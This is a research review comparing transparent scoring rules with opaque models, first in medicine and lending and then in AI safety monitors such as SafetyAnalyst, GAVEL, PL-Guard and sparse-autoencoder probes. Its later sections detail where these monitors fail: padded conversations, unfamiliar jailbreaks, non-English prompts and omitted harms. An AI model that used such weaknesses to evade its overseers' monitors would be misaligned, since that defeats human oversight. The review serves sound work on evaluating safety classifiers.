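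The regression's results also varied widely between health systems. In one, its AUC was 0.754, below the 0.808 of NEWS. In the largest, it was 0.812, slightly above the current eCART's 0.807.

The current version still scored higher than NEWS in new patients, with 0.828 against 0.767 in a further 205,946 admissions that Churpek and colleagues followed as they happened. This is good evidence that the gain is real, since the developers couldn't have tuned the model to patients who hadn't yet arrived.

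These AUCs can only be compared within a study. NEWS scored 0.829 in one paper and 0.766 in the other, probably in part because Edelson and colleagues sampled a single moment from each hospital stay while Churpek and colleagues used every moment. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for eCART. Two earlier studies at other hospitals found that the Epic index outperformed NEWS. One counted calls to the hospital's rapid response team as deteriorations, and staff may have made some of those calls because they saw a high Epic score.

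### Logistic regression against machine learning

The early-warning studies compare finished products, so they don't isolate the accuracy lost by using a simpler formula. To measure that loss, researchers have to give both models the same inputs and develop them with the same care. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, examined how often researchers do this. They collected 71 medical studies from 2016 and 2017 that had fitted both logistic regression and a machine learning model, and extracted 282 comparisons of AUC.

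They put a comparison at high risk of bias if any of five problems was present or couldn't be ruled out:

- The researchers tested a model in a biased or unclear way.
- They used the data to select variables beforehand for only one of the models.
- They treated continuous variables, such as age, differently.
- They considered different inputs for the two models.
- They corrected for a rare outcome in only one model.

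Christodoulou and colleagues found that machine learning clearly outperformed regression in the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias. Its average lead was 0.34 in the log odds of the AUC, which would mean an AUC of about 0.85 if regression's were 0.80. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. With regression at 0.80, machine learning's typical AUC could therefore still be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83.

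Biased testing was the most common problem, and it tends to favour flexible models. If a researcher tries 100 settings of a neural network on the test data and reports the best result, some of that result is luck. Plain logistic regression has no settings to try, so it doesn't benefit in this way. Giving the two kinds of model different variables can have a similar effect. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* (2024) reviewed 12 studies and put three at high risk of bias, all of which had done this.

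Small datasets also make flexible models erratic. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a 2025 review, covered models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen a blocked artery. The regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and the machine learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98).

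Christodoulou and colleagues' result may not hold for very large datasets. The median study had 1,250 patients and only eight cases of the rarer outcome for each candidate variable, which gives a flexible model little to learn from. The eCART dataset, by contrast, had 901,491 admissions. The review also provides little evidence about deep learning, since only three of the studies used neural networks with more than one hidden layer.

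Logistic regression also differs from a scorecard. Rounding and dropping inputs could make a scorecard less accurate, but its thresholds can capture a risk that is high at both very low and very high temperatures, which a basic regression can't. Only seven of the 71 studies clearly checked their regressions for nonlinear effects. In the others, a well-made scorecard might have been more accurate than the regression used to represent simple models.

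### Lending

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Baesens, Van Gestel and colleagues, 2003) compared 17 algorithms on eight sets of loan data, some from large banks in the UK and the Benelux countries. According to *Large-Scale Benchmarking of Classifiers*, a textbook chapter on this research, the best and worst algorithms differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points on five of the eight sets. A type of support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between good and bad loans, had the best average rank, but a neural network and logistic regression were close behind.

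Twelve years later, *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) updated the study with 41 algorithms, now including ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. The best ensemble's reported average lead over logistic regression was 1.5 to 2 percentage points of AUC, and around 3 points on a version of AUC that counts only false positive rates below 40%. The two scales aren't identical, but the difference matters for safety monitors. A refusal classifier that blocked 40% of harmless requests would be useless, so its operator cares about performance at low false positive rates, and an average over all thresholds can hide a larger gap there.

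The statistician David Hand has argued that the gains of new methods over simple ones are largely illusory. Lessmann and colleagues cite him to explain how papers that introduce a new algorithm can exaggerate its advantage. Its inventors know how to use it well but may be less skilled with older methods, and they may spend more effort tuning it. The evidence is also often limited. The credit studies Lessmann and colleagues reviewed used an average of 1.9 datasets each.

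Their own benchmark avoids much of the first problem, since they weren't promoting one new algorithm. Tuning is harder to equalise. They tried 171 settings for the standard neural network, 300 for one support vector machine, 27 for a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients and one for plain logistic regression, which has nothing to set. People who build scorecards instead spend their effort splitting income into sensible ranges, merging rare categories and adding a condition when they notice that two facts matter together. A benchmark has to include this work to show what a simple model can do.

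A real lead on the test data can also disappear in use, because future cases differ from past ones. The medical evidence is mixed. The 40-variable mortality card lost most of its advantage outside Boston, but eCART kept its lead over NEWS at hospitals outside its training data and in later patients. Hand therefore seems right to doubt many small gains in published comparisons, but his argument doesn't account for a large gain that survives a test like eCART's.

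### Ten columns on a loan application

More recent work on lending suggests that a transparent model can match a complex one, at least on one well-known dataset. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, used records from Lending Club, an online platform for loans between individuals. They trained their models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. Splitting the data by date is closer to real use than splitting it at random. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted.

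They compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees, and with an explainable boosting machine, which learns one curve for each input and adds up the values. A person can see on a chart how much a given income or loan amount contributes to the score. The explainable boosting machine can also include combinations of two inputs, but adding nine of these improved its F1 score by at most 0.4%.

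| Model | AUC with all inputs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 |
| XGBoost | 0.669 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.674 |

The transparent model performed slightly better and needed few inputs. Its AUC was still 0.672 with 20 inputs, and Schwartz and colleagues saw no substantial improvement beyond the top ten. A person could in principle read ten values off ten charts and add them up, although this is slower than using a card with whole-number points.

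Here the uneven tuning may have hurt the complex model, XGBoost, which might have come first with better tuning. Schwartz and colleagues say they didn't extensively optimise their starting models, and they consider it well established that boosted trees beat logistic regression in credit scoring. All three models were also fairly poor at ranking borrowers, which suggests that much of what decides whether someone repays wasn't in the data.

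For a rough estimate of what such a gap means for a lender, suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants would default and that the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width. If the lender is willing to turn away 160 of the 800 good borrowers, it would also turn away about 81 defaulters using a model with an AUC of 0.665, or about 84 using one with an AUC of 0.674. The better model therefore prevents about three more defaults per 1,000 applicants, which matters more to a large bank than to a small lender.

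Published estimates of the money at stake are hard to compare. The textbook chapter says that switching from logistic regression to an ensemble is worth 0.1% to 0.3% of expected profit per loan, and attributes the estimate to Lessmann and colleagues. But the chapter says Lessmann and colleagues used a measure of maximum profit, while their own paper describes a method based on the costs of different errors, so the figure may not be reliable. Schwartz and colleagues cite research by Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó suggesting that machine learning could cut the capital that regulators require a bank to hold by 12.4% to 17%. Required capital isn't profit, so the two estimates could both be right. A modest improvement in ranking can look trivial or substantial depending on which of the two a lender measures.

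### Who made the columns?

In both fields, people do much of the difficult work before a scoring rule is applied. The breast-cancer card in the previous section reached an AUC of 0.859 on patients that Liu and colleagues had held back for testing. That is impressive for five conditions, but a radiologist first has to look at the mammogram and decide whether a shape is irregular or a margin spiky. Similarly, someone has to examine a patient's responses to get a coma score. For the mortality cards, researchers also reduced a day of changing heart rates and blood pressures to their highest and lowest values, and took their list of variables from earlier scores.

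Lending data can be even more refined. The most important input to two of Schwartz and colleagues' three models was the borrower's FICO score, a credit score that already summarises a history of borrowing and repayment. Another important input was the ratio of debt to income, which lenders use because they know it matters. These inputs leave fewer patterns for a model to find, and a simple formula can capture most of them.

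The accuracy cost of a card that starts from raw data has two parts:

total cost = (best model on raw data − best model on the columns) + (best model on the columns − card)

The difference in the first bracket is the accuracy lost by reducing the world to columns in a table, and the difference in the second is the accuracy lost by scoring those columns with a simple rule. Two models that use the same table share the first loss, so comparing them doesn't measure it. Most of the small gaps in medicine and lending estimate only the second loss. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded models that made predictions for individual images or signals, as well as models built on other very high-dimensional data, so their average difference of zero doesn't cover the cases where making the columns is likely to lose the most accuracy.

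In the mortality study, Zhu and colleagues had tens of thousands of detailed records from Boston, but they couldn't calculate APACHE for any of the patients because they lacked one input. The score requires the reason for each patient's admission, which was difficult to obtain from the database. A language-processing program might have inferred it from the written notes, but nobody had shown that such a program would do so reliably.

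For a safety monitor, nearly every column is like that one, because conditions such as "threatens a penalty" have to be judged from the message. Suppose a language model fills in the scam card from the first section and correctly spots each condition 90% of the time, with independent errors. A scam that claims official authority, threatens a penalty and asks for payment, but sets no deadline, should score 6 and get flagged. If the language model misses any one of the three conditions, the total drops to 4 and the scam gets through. It finds all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the service misses 27% of these scams even though the card's points are perfect. A guard model that reads the message directly doesn't depend on those three judgments, so it could be much more accurate than the card even if no better card exists.

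## How accurate are safety classifiers that decide by a visible rule?

Several research groups have built safety classifiers that make their final decision by a rule a person can read. Two of these, SafetyAnalyst and GAVEL, did better on average than comparable opaque classifiers in their developers' own tests. Those averages show less than they seem to, because almost all of SafetyAnalyst's lead comes from one test set, GAVEL's developers wrote both the rules and the test conversations, and both systems use a neural network to produce the rule's inputs. Newer systems, in which a language model works through a checklist, did better than asking the same model for a single overall verdict in one comparison but made more mistakes in another.

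### Showing a rule and deciding by it

A guard model can be given a readable rule and not use it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives the example of a rule that data must be deleted within ninety days and a company that kept data for four hundred. A guard model correctly flags the case, but it also does so when the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Removing or replacing the rule left detection accuracy unchanged for every guard model in the study.

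Showing an explanation next to a verdict doesn't let people check the verdict. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a classifier that marks the words that make a prompt unsafe, such as "hack" and "steal". But one part of the network gives the verdict and another marks the words, so nobody can work out the verdict from the marked words.

SafetyAnalyst and GAVEL calculate the verdict from the rule itself, so if an operator deletes a line from it, the verdicts that depended on that line change.

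### SafetyAnalyst's tree of harms and benefits

*SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of the same name that decides whether a prompt is safe to answer. It uses two language models with eight billion parameters each. One lists the harms that would follow if an assistant answered helpfully, and the other lists the benefits. Each list branches from the people or groups affected, to the actions that could harm or help them, to the effects of each action. Every effect gets a likelihood (low, medium or high), an extent (from minor to major) and a label for whether it is immediate.

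A formula then turns the tree into one number:

harmfulness = sum over all effects of (γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy)

W_action depends on which of 16 categories a harmful action belongs to, such as deception or child harm. Benefits are subtracted, and γ contains the discounts for benefits and for later effects. The system flags the prompt if the sum is above zero. The formula has 28 adjustable weights: 16 for the categories, five for the likelihood and extent of harms, five for the likelihood and extent of benefits, and two discounts.

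Li and colleagues fitted these weights to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic prompts. Like RiskSLIM, they minimised a logistic loss, but their weights can be any fraction between 0 and 1. Five hundred examples can be enough to fit 28 weights. Training the two language models to write trees took far more data, 18.5 million features that larger models generated for about 19,000 prompts.

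Li and colleagues give the example prompt "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" The largest harm on its tree, damage to the social standing of people at risk of phishing, contributes 0.21, and two financial losses contribute 0.07 each. The three largest benefits, all from people learning to recognise scams, contribute −0.13 each. These six effects add up to −0.04, and the rest of the tree brings the total to −0.05, so the prompt just passes. All three harms fall under deception, so an operator wanting a stricter system could raise the deception weight by a fifth, which would add at least 0.07 to the total and get the prompt flagged. This wouldn't require retraining a language model, but it would also change the score of every other prompt with a deception harm on its tree.

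Anyone can also read the fitted weights and object to them. Defamation has the largest weight, ahead of child harm and self-harm, a ranking few operators would choose deliberately. When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the likelihood labels, the F1 score on one set of prompts fell from 90.9 to 82.0. Shuffling the extent or immediacy labels lowered it by less than half a point, so a shorter formula might do about as well.

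### Where SafetyAnalyst's lead comes from

Li and colleagues compared SafetyAnalyst with nine moderation systems and with GPT-4. The strongest of the nine was WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters. The figures are F1 scores in percent. The GPT-4 column gives GPT-4o's scores for the two largest test sets.

| Test set | Prompts | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
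| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| **Average, weighted by prompts** | | **81.2** | **71.7** | **81.6** |

WildGuard did better on four of the six sets. SafetyAnalyst has the higher average because SORRY-Bench, which contains more than half of the prompts, accounts for practically all of the 9.5-point difference. If every set counted equally, WildGuard would lead by 87.0 to 86.6.

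Part of the gap on SORRY-Bench is probably unrelated to visible rules. WildGuard failed to identify unsafe prompts in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil, and the two systems were built on different language models, which may differ in how well they handle those languages. SafetyAnalyst was also the most robust system against prompts that used persuasion, such as a false endorsement by an expert, and writing out the consequences may have helped with these prompts.

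The scores also provide little information about false alarms, because only WildGuardTest contains harmless prompts. On the other sets, a classifier that flagged everything would score 100. F1 on an all-harmful set depends only on recall, which equals F1 / (2 − F1) when both are fractions. By this formula, SafetyAnalyst caught about 80 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, while WildGuard caught 99. On SORRY-Bench, SafetyAnalyst caught about 61% and WildGuard about 41%. On WildGuardTest, SafetyAnalyst scored 0.8 points lower than WildGuard on ordinary prompts and 5.9 points lower on adversarial ones.

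WildGuard dates from 2024, and developers can now compare against newer guard models. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 as baselines. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests and 99.0 on HarmBench, though it uses a different version of F1. GLiGuard also has a simple visible rule, which flags a prompt if either a general safety classifier or a harm-category classifier is positive. Adding the second condition raised its average by 0.7 points but lowered its score on OpenAI's moderation dataset by 4.0 points.

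### Four hundred effects to check

SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard on the same hardware. Running its two language models in parallel would halve that time. Most of the time goes into writing the tree, which is much bigger than "28 weights" suggests. A harmful prompt's tree has on average 15 stakeholders, each with 3.9 harmful and 4.4 beneficial actions. Each harmful action has on average 3.6 effects, and each beneficial action has 3.1. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 415 effects per tree. If a person needed fifteen seconds to look up and multiply the weights for each effect, checking one verdict would take about an hour and three quarters. The system is therefore hardly simulatable by Lipton's standard, even though its formula is readable.

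The individual judgements are no easier to check. Li and colleagues had 126 online workers rate samples from the trees. Counting only ratings of plausible or implausible, the workers found SafetyAnalyst's stakeholders plausible 76.5% of the time, but its harmful effects only 54.4% of the time.

A sum of such doubtful items may classify prompts as well as it does because of the length of the list. By the same multiplication, a harmful prompt gets about 211 harmful effects and a harmless one about 89. If a language model lists more harms whenever a prompt looks bad, its overall judgment of the prompt affects the total through the number of items, even when many of them are wrong. The weights would then appear to explain a verdict that came mostly from the list's length. Capping the number of effects would test this.

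A tree can also omit the effect that matters most. One HarmBench prompt is a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants under twelve months, and SafetyAnalyst failed to identify the physical harm to the infants. A reviewer who knew about the danger could catch the omission, but would have to notice one missing line among hundreds.

The comparison with WildGuard doesn't measure the accuracy cost of the formula, because the two systems also differ in their underlying language model and training data. A matched test would train the same eight-billion-parameter model on the same prompts to give a verdict directly. Li and colleagues varied which models wrote the tree, fitting the weights separately each time. On 300 held-out WildJailbreak prompts, trees from GPT-4o gave an F1 of 91.8, and trees from the small models gave 88.8. So the quality of the inputs can change F1 by three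 points even when the form of the rule stays the same.

### GAVEL's rules over activations

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's activations during a conversation for 23 "cognitive elements". Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content, and six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human. The other seven are topics, such as taxation.

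Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write about 300 short examples of each element. They gave each example to the model they wanted to monitor, told it to think about the element while revising the text, and recorded its activations. They then trained a small recurrent network on these recordings to estimate the probability of each element. The network reads a sequence piece by piece and carries a summary forward. An element is marked as present if its probability passes a threshold anywhere in the conversation, and a rule then combines these marks with AND and OR.

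The rule for phishing is:

create content AND (instruct to click OR instruct to provide something OR personal information)

Suppose a user asks for a fake bank email telling customers to click a link or lose their accounts. If the detector ticks "create content" and "instruct to click", the rule fires. A reviewer can see which two ticks triggered it and where in the conversation they occurred. The paper gives this rule twice, but the readable version has "grant" access where the formula has "provide". Any careful reader can catch that kind of mistake, which has no equivalent in an opaque classifier.

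The whole system adds only 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the monitored model takes per token. It is far faster than SafetyAnalyst because the detector doesn't generate any text.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and three types of scam. GAVEL's average AUC was 0.99. An opaque classifier that read activations from the same model but learned the nine categories directly averaged 0.97. The difference comes from phishing and election propaganda, where GAVEL scored 0.99 on both and the opaque classifier scored 0.89 and 0.90. Both averaged 0.99 on the other seven categories.

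Even that lead is hard to attribute to the rules, because the two systems also differed in their training data and labels. GAVEL's detector was trained on short texts labelled by element. The opaque classifier was trained on 9,000 harmful conversations and apparently no harmless ones, which could explain why it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing.

The test also suited GAVEL because its developers wrote rules for exactly these nine categories, and GPT-4.1 generated both the test conversations and the detector's training examples. The results show that rules can work very well when their author knows what misuse to expect. On other groups' datasets, for which an automated tool wrote the elements and rules, GAVEL's recall ranged from 0.76 on phishing to 0.98 on homophobic content. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't give false positive rates for those tests.

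### Broad rules with few false alarms

The opaque classifier raised fewer false alarms on ordinary conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of a sample from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations with an assistant, while the opaque classifier flagged 3%. Since most traffic is harmless, that difference could outweigh GAVEL's lead in AUC. On DialogSum, a set of everyday dialogues, GAVEL flagged 0.8% and the opaque classifier flagged 0%.

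The broad wording of the rules may be the reason. The phishing rule also covers a bakery's newsletter that asks customers to click for opening hours. The elections rule is "create content AND electoral politics", which covers a school essay about an election. People often ask assistants for help with writing, so rules like these probably raise many false alarms.

Yet GAVEL flagged only 1% of the harmless election conversations in one of the developers' tests, while GPT-4 flagged 30% of them when its prompt included the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, and none without those definitions. Apparently many of these conversations fit the rule as GPT-4 understood it, but GAVEL's detector didn't mark the rule's elements as present. The detector seems to have learned something narrower than the elements' names suggest. That made GAVEL more accurate here, but the improvement came from the hidden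 part of the system, and someone who relied on the written rule would have predicted the wrong verdicts. The paper's false positive rates also aren't entirely consistent, with 0%, 4% and 14% given in different places for online shopping scams.

GAVEL's most impressive result is on deceptive marketing. A language model pretends to give neutral medical advice while promoting a particular service. The rule is:

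healthcare AND (being deceptive OR promoting) AND (building trust OR role playing)

GAVEL caught 73% of 250 such conversations and flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones. GPT-4, reading the text, caught 24% and flagged no harmless ones. This suggests that activations can reveal covert promotion that a reader of the text would miss, though GPT-4 is several generations old. The test doesn't show that the rule helped, because it didn't include an opaque classifier of activations for comparison.

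When attackers padded harmful conversations with irrelevant text, GAVEL's average recall was 94%, while GPT-4's fell to 23%. In these tests, a tick lasted for the whole conversation, so padding could not remove it. But this also gives a long harmless conversation more chances to collect a combination of ticks that causes a false alarm. A developer can shorten the period over which ticks count, but may then miss scams that unfold slowly.

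### Checklists against a single verdict

Newer systems ask a language model several narrow questions and combine the answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods for judging whether a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards, had succeeded. Five used the same language model as judge, so comparing those five avoids differences between models, one of the main confounders in the SafetyAnalyst and GAVEL comparisons.

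The best method, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions. It finds the parts of the response that answer each one, grades the answers on a five-level scale and adds up the weighted grades. Suppose three sub-questions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the response doesn't answer the first, half answers the second and fully answers the third. The total is 0 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35. JADES would count this jailbreak as at least partly successful because the total is above the threshold of 0.25.

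JADES reached an F1 of 92.5%, compared with 81.2% for JailbreakBench, in which the judge gives one overall verdict. On a second dataset, the scores were 89.3% and 69.6%. JADES's developers built the first dataset, but a competing method's developers built the second, so testing JADES on its developers' own data can't easily explain both results. Some of the gap could still arise because the methods differ in how useful an answer must be to count as a success.

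A visible rule alone wasn't enough for high accuracy. JailbreakRadar, which requires three conditions to hold, did much worse than JADES. HarmBench, an opaque classifier trained for the task, reached 88.5% on the first dataset despite using an older language model. Reviewers also couldn't learn JADES as a fixed checklist, because its sub-questions depend on the request. And JADES grades finished responses to requests already known to be harmful, which is easier than a refusal classifier's job of recognising harmful requests among harmless ones.

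Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, tested a checklist closer to that job. PL-Guard gives a language model the user's request, a draft response and 16 statements that could be true or false. It reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False" and calculates

p = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

for each statement. Logical rules combine these values. For example, a rule might say that a response is unsafe if the request is harmful and the response contains harmful instructions. If the strongest such rule exceeds 0.5, the system refuses or rewrites the response. Otherwise it checks whether the draft refused something harmless.

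Chatterji and colleagues compared PL-Guard with a single verdict from the same model, Phi-3, on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. A separate language model graded the final responses.

| Method | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 5 | 44 |
| Single verdict | 13 | 12 |
| PL-Guard, 4 statements | 41 | 4 |
| PL-Guard, 16 statements | 36 | 1 |
| PL-Guard, 24 statements | 36 | 1 |

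PL-Guard with 16 statements made 37 mistakes, compared with 25 for the single verdict, but it let through 11 fewer unsafe responses. An operator might reasonably prefer either. The comparison doesn't show which method better separates safe from unsafe prompts, because Chatterji and colleagues didn't set the thresholds so that both refused at the same rate. A stricter single verdict might have done as well as PL-Guard.

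Shortening the list to four statements reduced accuracy only slightly, perhaps because some statements largely determine the classification by themselves. One of Chatterji and colleagues' examples is "the user request is harmful". A reviewer who sees that statement marked true learns almost nothing about why, because the model has already made the difficult decision about whether the request is harmful before the visible rule is applied.

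More specific checklist items don't guarantee good results either. *ConceptGuard* (2025) counts named concepts related to jailbreaks in a model's activations. One rule, which blocks a prompt when at least a set number of these concepts appear, caught 82.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 41.2% of safe ones. Another rule, based on the total number of activations, caught 70.0% of harmful prompts and blocked 23.6% of safe ones.

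### When a policy doesn't fit on a checklist

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue that checklists and weighted rules are too limited for many real policies. Suppose a company wants to alert a manager when a customer raises the same problem three times, unless an employee has already offered a refund for it. The monitor has to identify each problem, count the complaints about it and check whether a refund was offered for that problem. A fixed list of points can't do this unless someone hides the whole calculation inside one condition.

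The SCOPE system translates a written policy into a computer program. Small language models answer narrow questions about parts of a conversation, and Python code counts, compares and combines the answers. During development, other language models search for cases where the program departs from the policy, and SCOPE revises the questions or the code. On four policy tasks with 163 to 371 examples each, SCOPE had the highest average accuracy among the methods compared. With inexpensive models, it was about as accurate as frontier reasoning models asked directly for a verdict. Its verdicts also stayed nearly fixed across repeated runs, while the reasoning models changed a substantial share of theirs.

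This is encouraging for visible rules, but Mazza and Levi's rules aren't visible in the same way as a scorecard. A programmer can read the code and trace a verdict to particular answers, but a moderator working by hand probably can't. SCOPE also tends to split the policy into more questions when the models answering them are weaker, so the version that is cheapest to run may take the longest to check.

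A final verdict can be easier for people to check than the narrower questions behind it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) had nine people review 40 responses using a rule that combines two judgements, whether a response legitimises harm and whether it enables harm. The reviewers' reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 on legitimisation and 0.63 on enablement. Reviewers can therefore agree that a response is unsafe while disagreeing about why. A monitor that shows its answers to the narrower questions gives reviewers more to inspect, but a reviewer's disagreement with one of those answers doesn't necessarily mean the monitor is wrong.

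## What is lost when a monitor's inputs must be few and nameable?

SafetyAnalyst and GAVEL differed from the opaque systems they were compared with in too many ways to show how much a visible rule reduces accuracy. Other experiments keep the task, the data and the underlying language model the same, and require only that the classifier's inputs be few or nameable. On narrow tasks with familiar data, this usually lowers AUC or F1 by one or two hundredths. The loss is larger when the task has many possible answers, and it can be very large when the data change. The inputs' names are also wrong often enough that a reviewer can't rely on them without checking.

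### Features instead of raw activations

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to turn a language model's activations into inputs a person can name. It converts the activations at each token into a much longer list of features, then rebuilds the activations from that list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately with a limit on how many features can be active at once, so perhaps a hundred out of tens of thousands are above zero at any token. Many features seem to respond to one recognisable thing, such as basketball. Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate the feature most and asking for a description.

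Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether a probe can work from these features in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they ran Google's open model Gemma-2-9B on the texts and recorded its activations at the last token. They fitted an ordinary probe, a logistic regression, to all the activations. They fitted a feature probe to only the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples.

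The paper's appendix lists results for 46 of the tasks. The ordinary probe's AUC averages 0.934 and the 128-feature probe's averages 0.919, a gap of 0.015. The feature probe did better on only one task. The gap varies a lot between tasks. Both probes score 1.000 at detecting the phrase "living room", but the ordinary probe scores 0.891 and the feature probe 0.823 at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. On hate speech, they score 0.722 and 0.674 respectively.

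Using more features helped on almost every task, usually a little at a time. The gains did not level off early, as they would have if a handful of features captured each concept. A sparser autoencoder also widens the average gap, from 0.015 with 408 features active per token to 0.026 with about 68, even though the probe can still use 128 features.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help when an ordinary probe is hard to fit, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to overfit. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made positive cases very rare or very common, and flipped up to half the labels. On average, feature probes did no better than ordinary probes in any of these conditions.

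In one comparison, feature probes seemed to do better mostly because they used the whole text instead of only its last token. Probes that took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat the ordinary last-token probe on nine of the 46 tasks, but on only four when ordinary probes also used the whole text. On hate speech, the last-token probe had an AUC of 0.722, compared with 0.788 for the whole-text feature probe and 0.812 for an ordinary whole-text probe. The same difference in how much text was used may explain why researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for features.

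The researchers then changed the test data on eight tasks, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The feature probes often generalized less well to the changed data than the ordinary ones. The feature for living rooms, for instance, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it isn't active at all on the French phrase for "living room".

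### Detecting harmful intent

In the most relevant test for refusal classifiers, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to recognise prompts with harmful intent, using a chat version of the same Gemma model. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and making others harmless, for instance by asking how many words the prompt contains. The 4,046 training examples and the 3,850 examples in the unfamiliar test came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks.

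The ordinary probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the test with unfamiliar prompts. A single feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features were enough to fit the training data and score almost perfectly on familiar test data, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted that using fewer features would help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with thousands of inputs has more chances to learn accidental patterns.

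A further test separates the loss caused by using nameable inputs from the loss caused by using few. Smith and colleagues fitted an ordinary probe to activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt from all its features. Because the number of features wasn't limited, any loss had to come from translating activations into features. The probe lost 0.002 on familiar test data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations reduced the loss on unfamiliar data to 0.039. The translation evidently leaves out information that matters mainly in new conditions, and letting a monitor use more of the features can't restore it.

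Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple ideas and that the autoencoder may have learned those ideas badly. They suspect a mixture. The ordinary probe's success shows that the activations did contain the information.

The comparison favoured the ordinary probe in one respect. The team noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before fitting the final probes, so the ordinary probe could not learn them. Subhash and Josh, who led the 113-task study, report a similar experience in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Features made faults in the datasets much easier to find, although the pair eventually found the same faults with ordinary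 probes. A developer might therefore use named features to clean the training data but leave them out of the monitor.

After these results, the DeepMind team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, objects that such tests mostly use clean labels and data that barely changes, so they may understate how useful features are in practice. This objection is only partly fair, because both studies included changed data and Kantamneni and colleagues corrupted labels on purpose. But they flipped labels at random, whereas human labellers tend to repeat the same mistake, so the objection may still hold for messy real-world labels.

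Ordinary probes don't always transfer well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked inside Gemma 2 for signs that a question can't be answered. On familiar data, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and an ordinary probe about 90%. On new datasets, both were erratic. The ordinary probe did badly on questions about celebrities and unknown people, while a few features did fairly well. Combining features improved results on the familiar data but didn't beat the best single feature elsewhere. Some features did work well on the new data, but searching the original data didn't reveal them, so a developer who didn't yet have the new data couldn't have picked them out.

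### Concepts learned with the classifier

An autoencoder isn't trained on the classifier's task, so its features may leave out information that the task requires. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem by learning the features and the classifier together. Its final output depends only on intermediate variables that people can inspect.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attach a small network to each of several layers of a language model. It turns the activations at that layer into 40 to 64 concept values, and the final classifier uses nothing else. Nobody tells the system what the concepts should be. Training favours concepts that are distinct and seldom active, and other language models name them afterwards. To find out which concepts led to a verdict, a reviewer can calculate each one's contribution:

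contribution = weight of the layer × value of the concept × weight of the concept in the classifier

The researchers compared this system with the same language model trained without concepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Task | Possible answers | Measure | Without concepts | Through concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 4 | accuracy | 0.948 | 0.944 |
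| Whether a comment is toxic | 2 | F1 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
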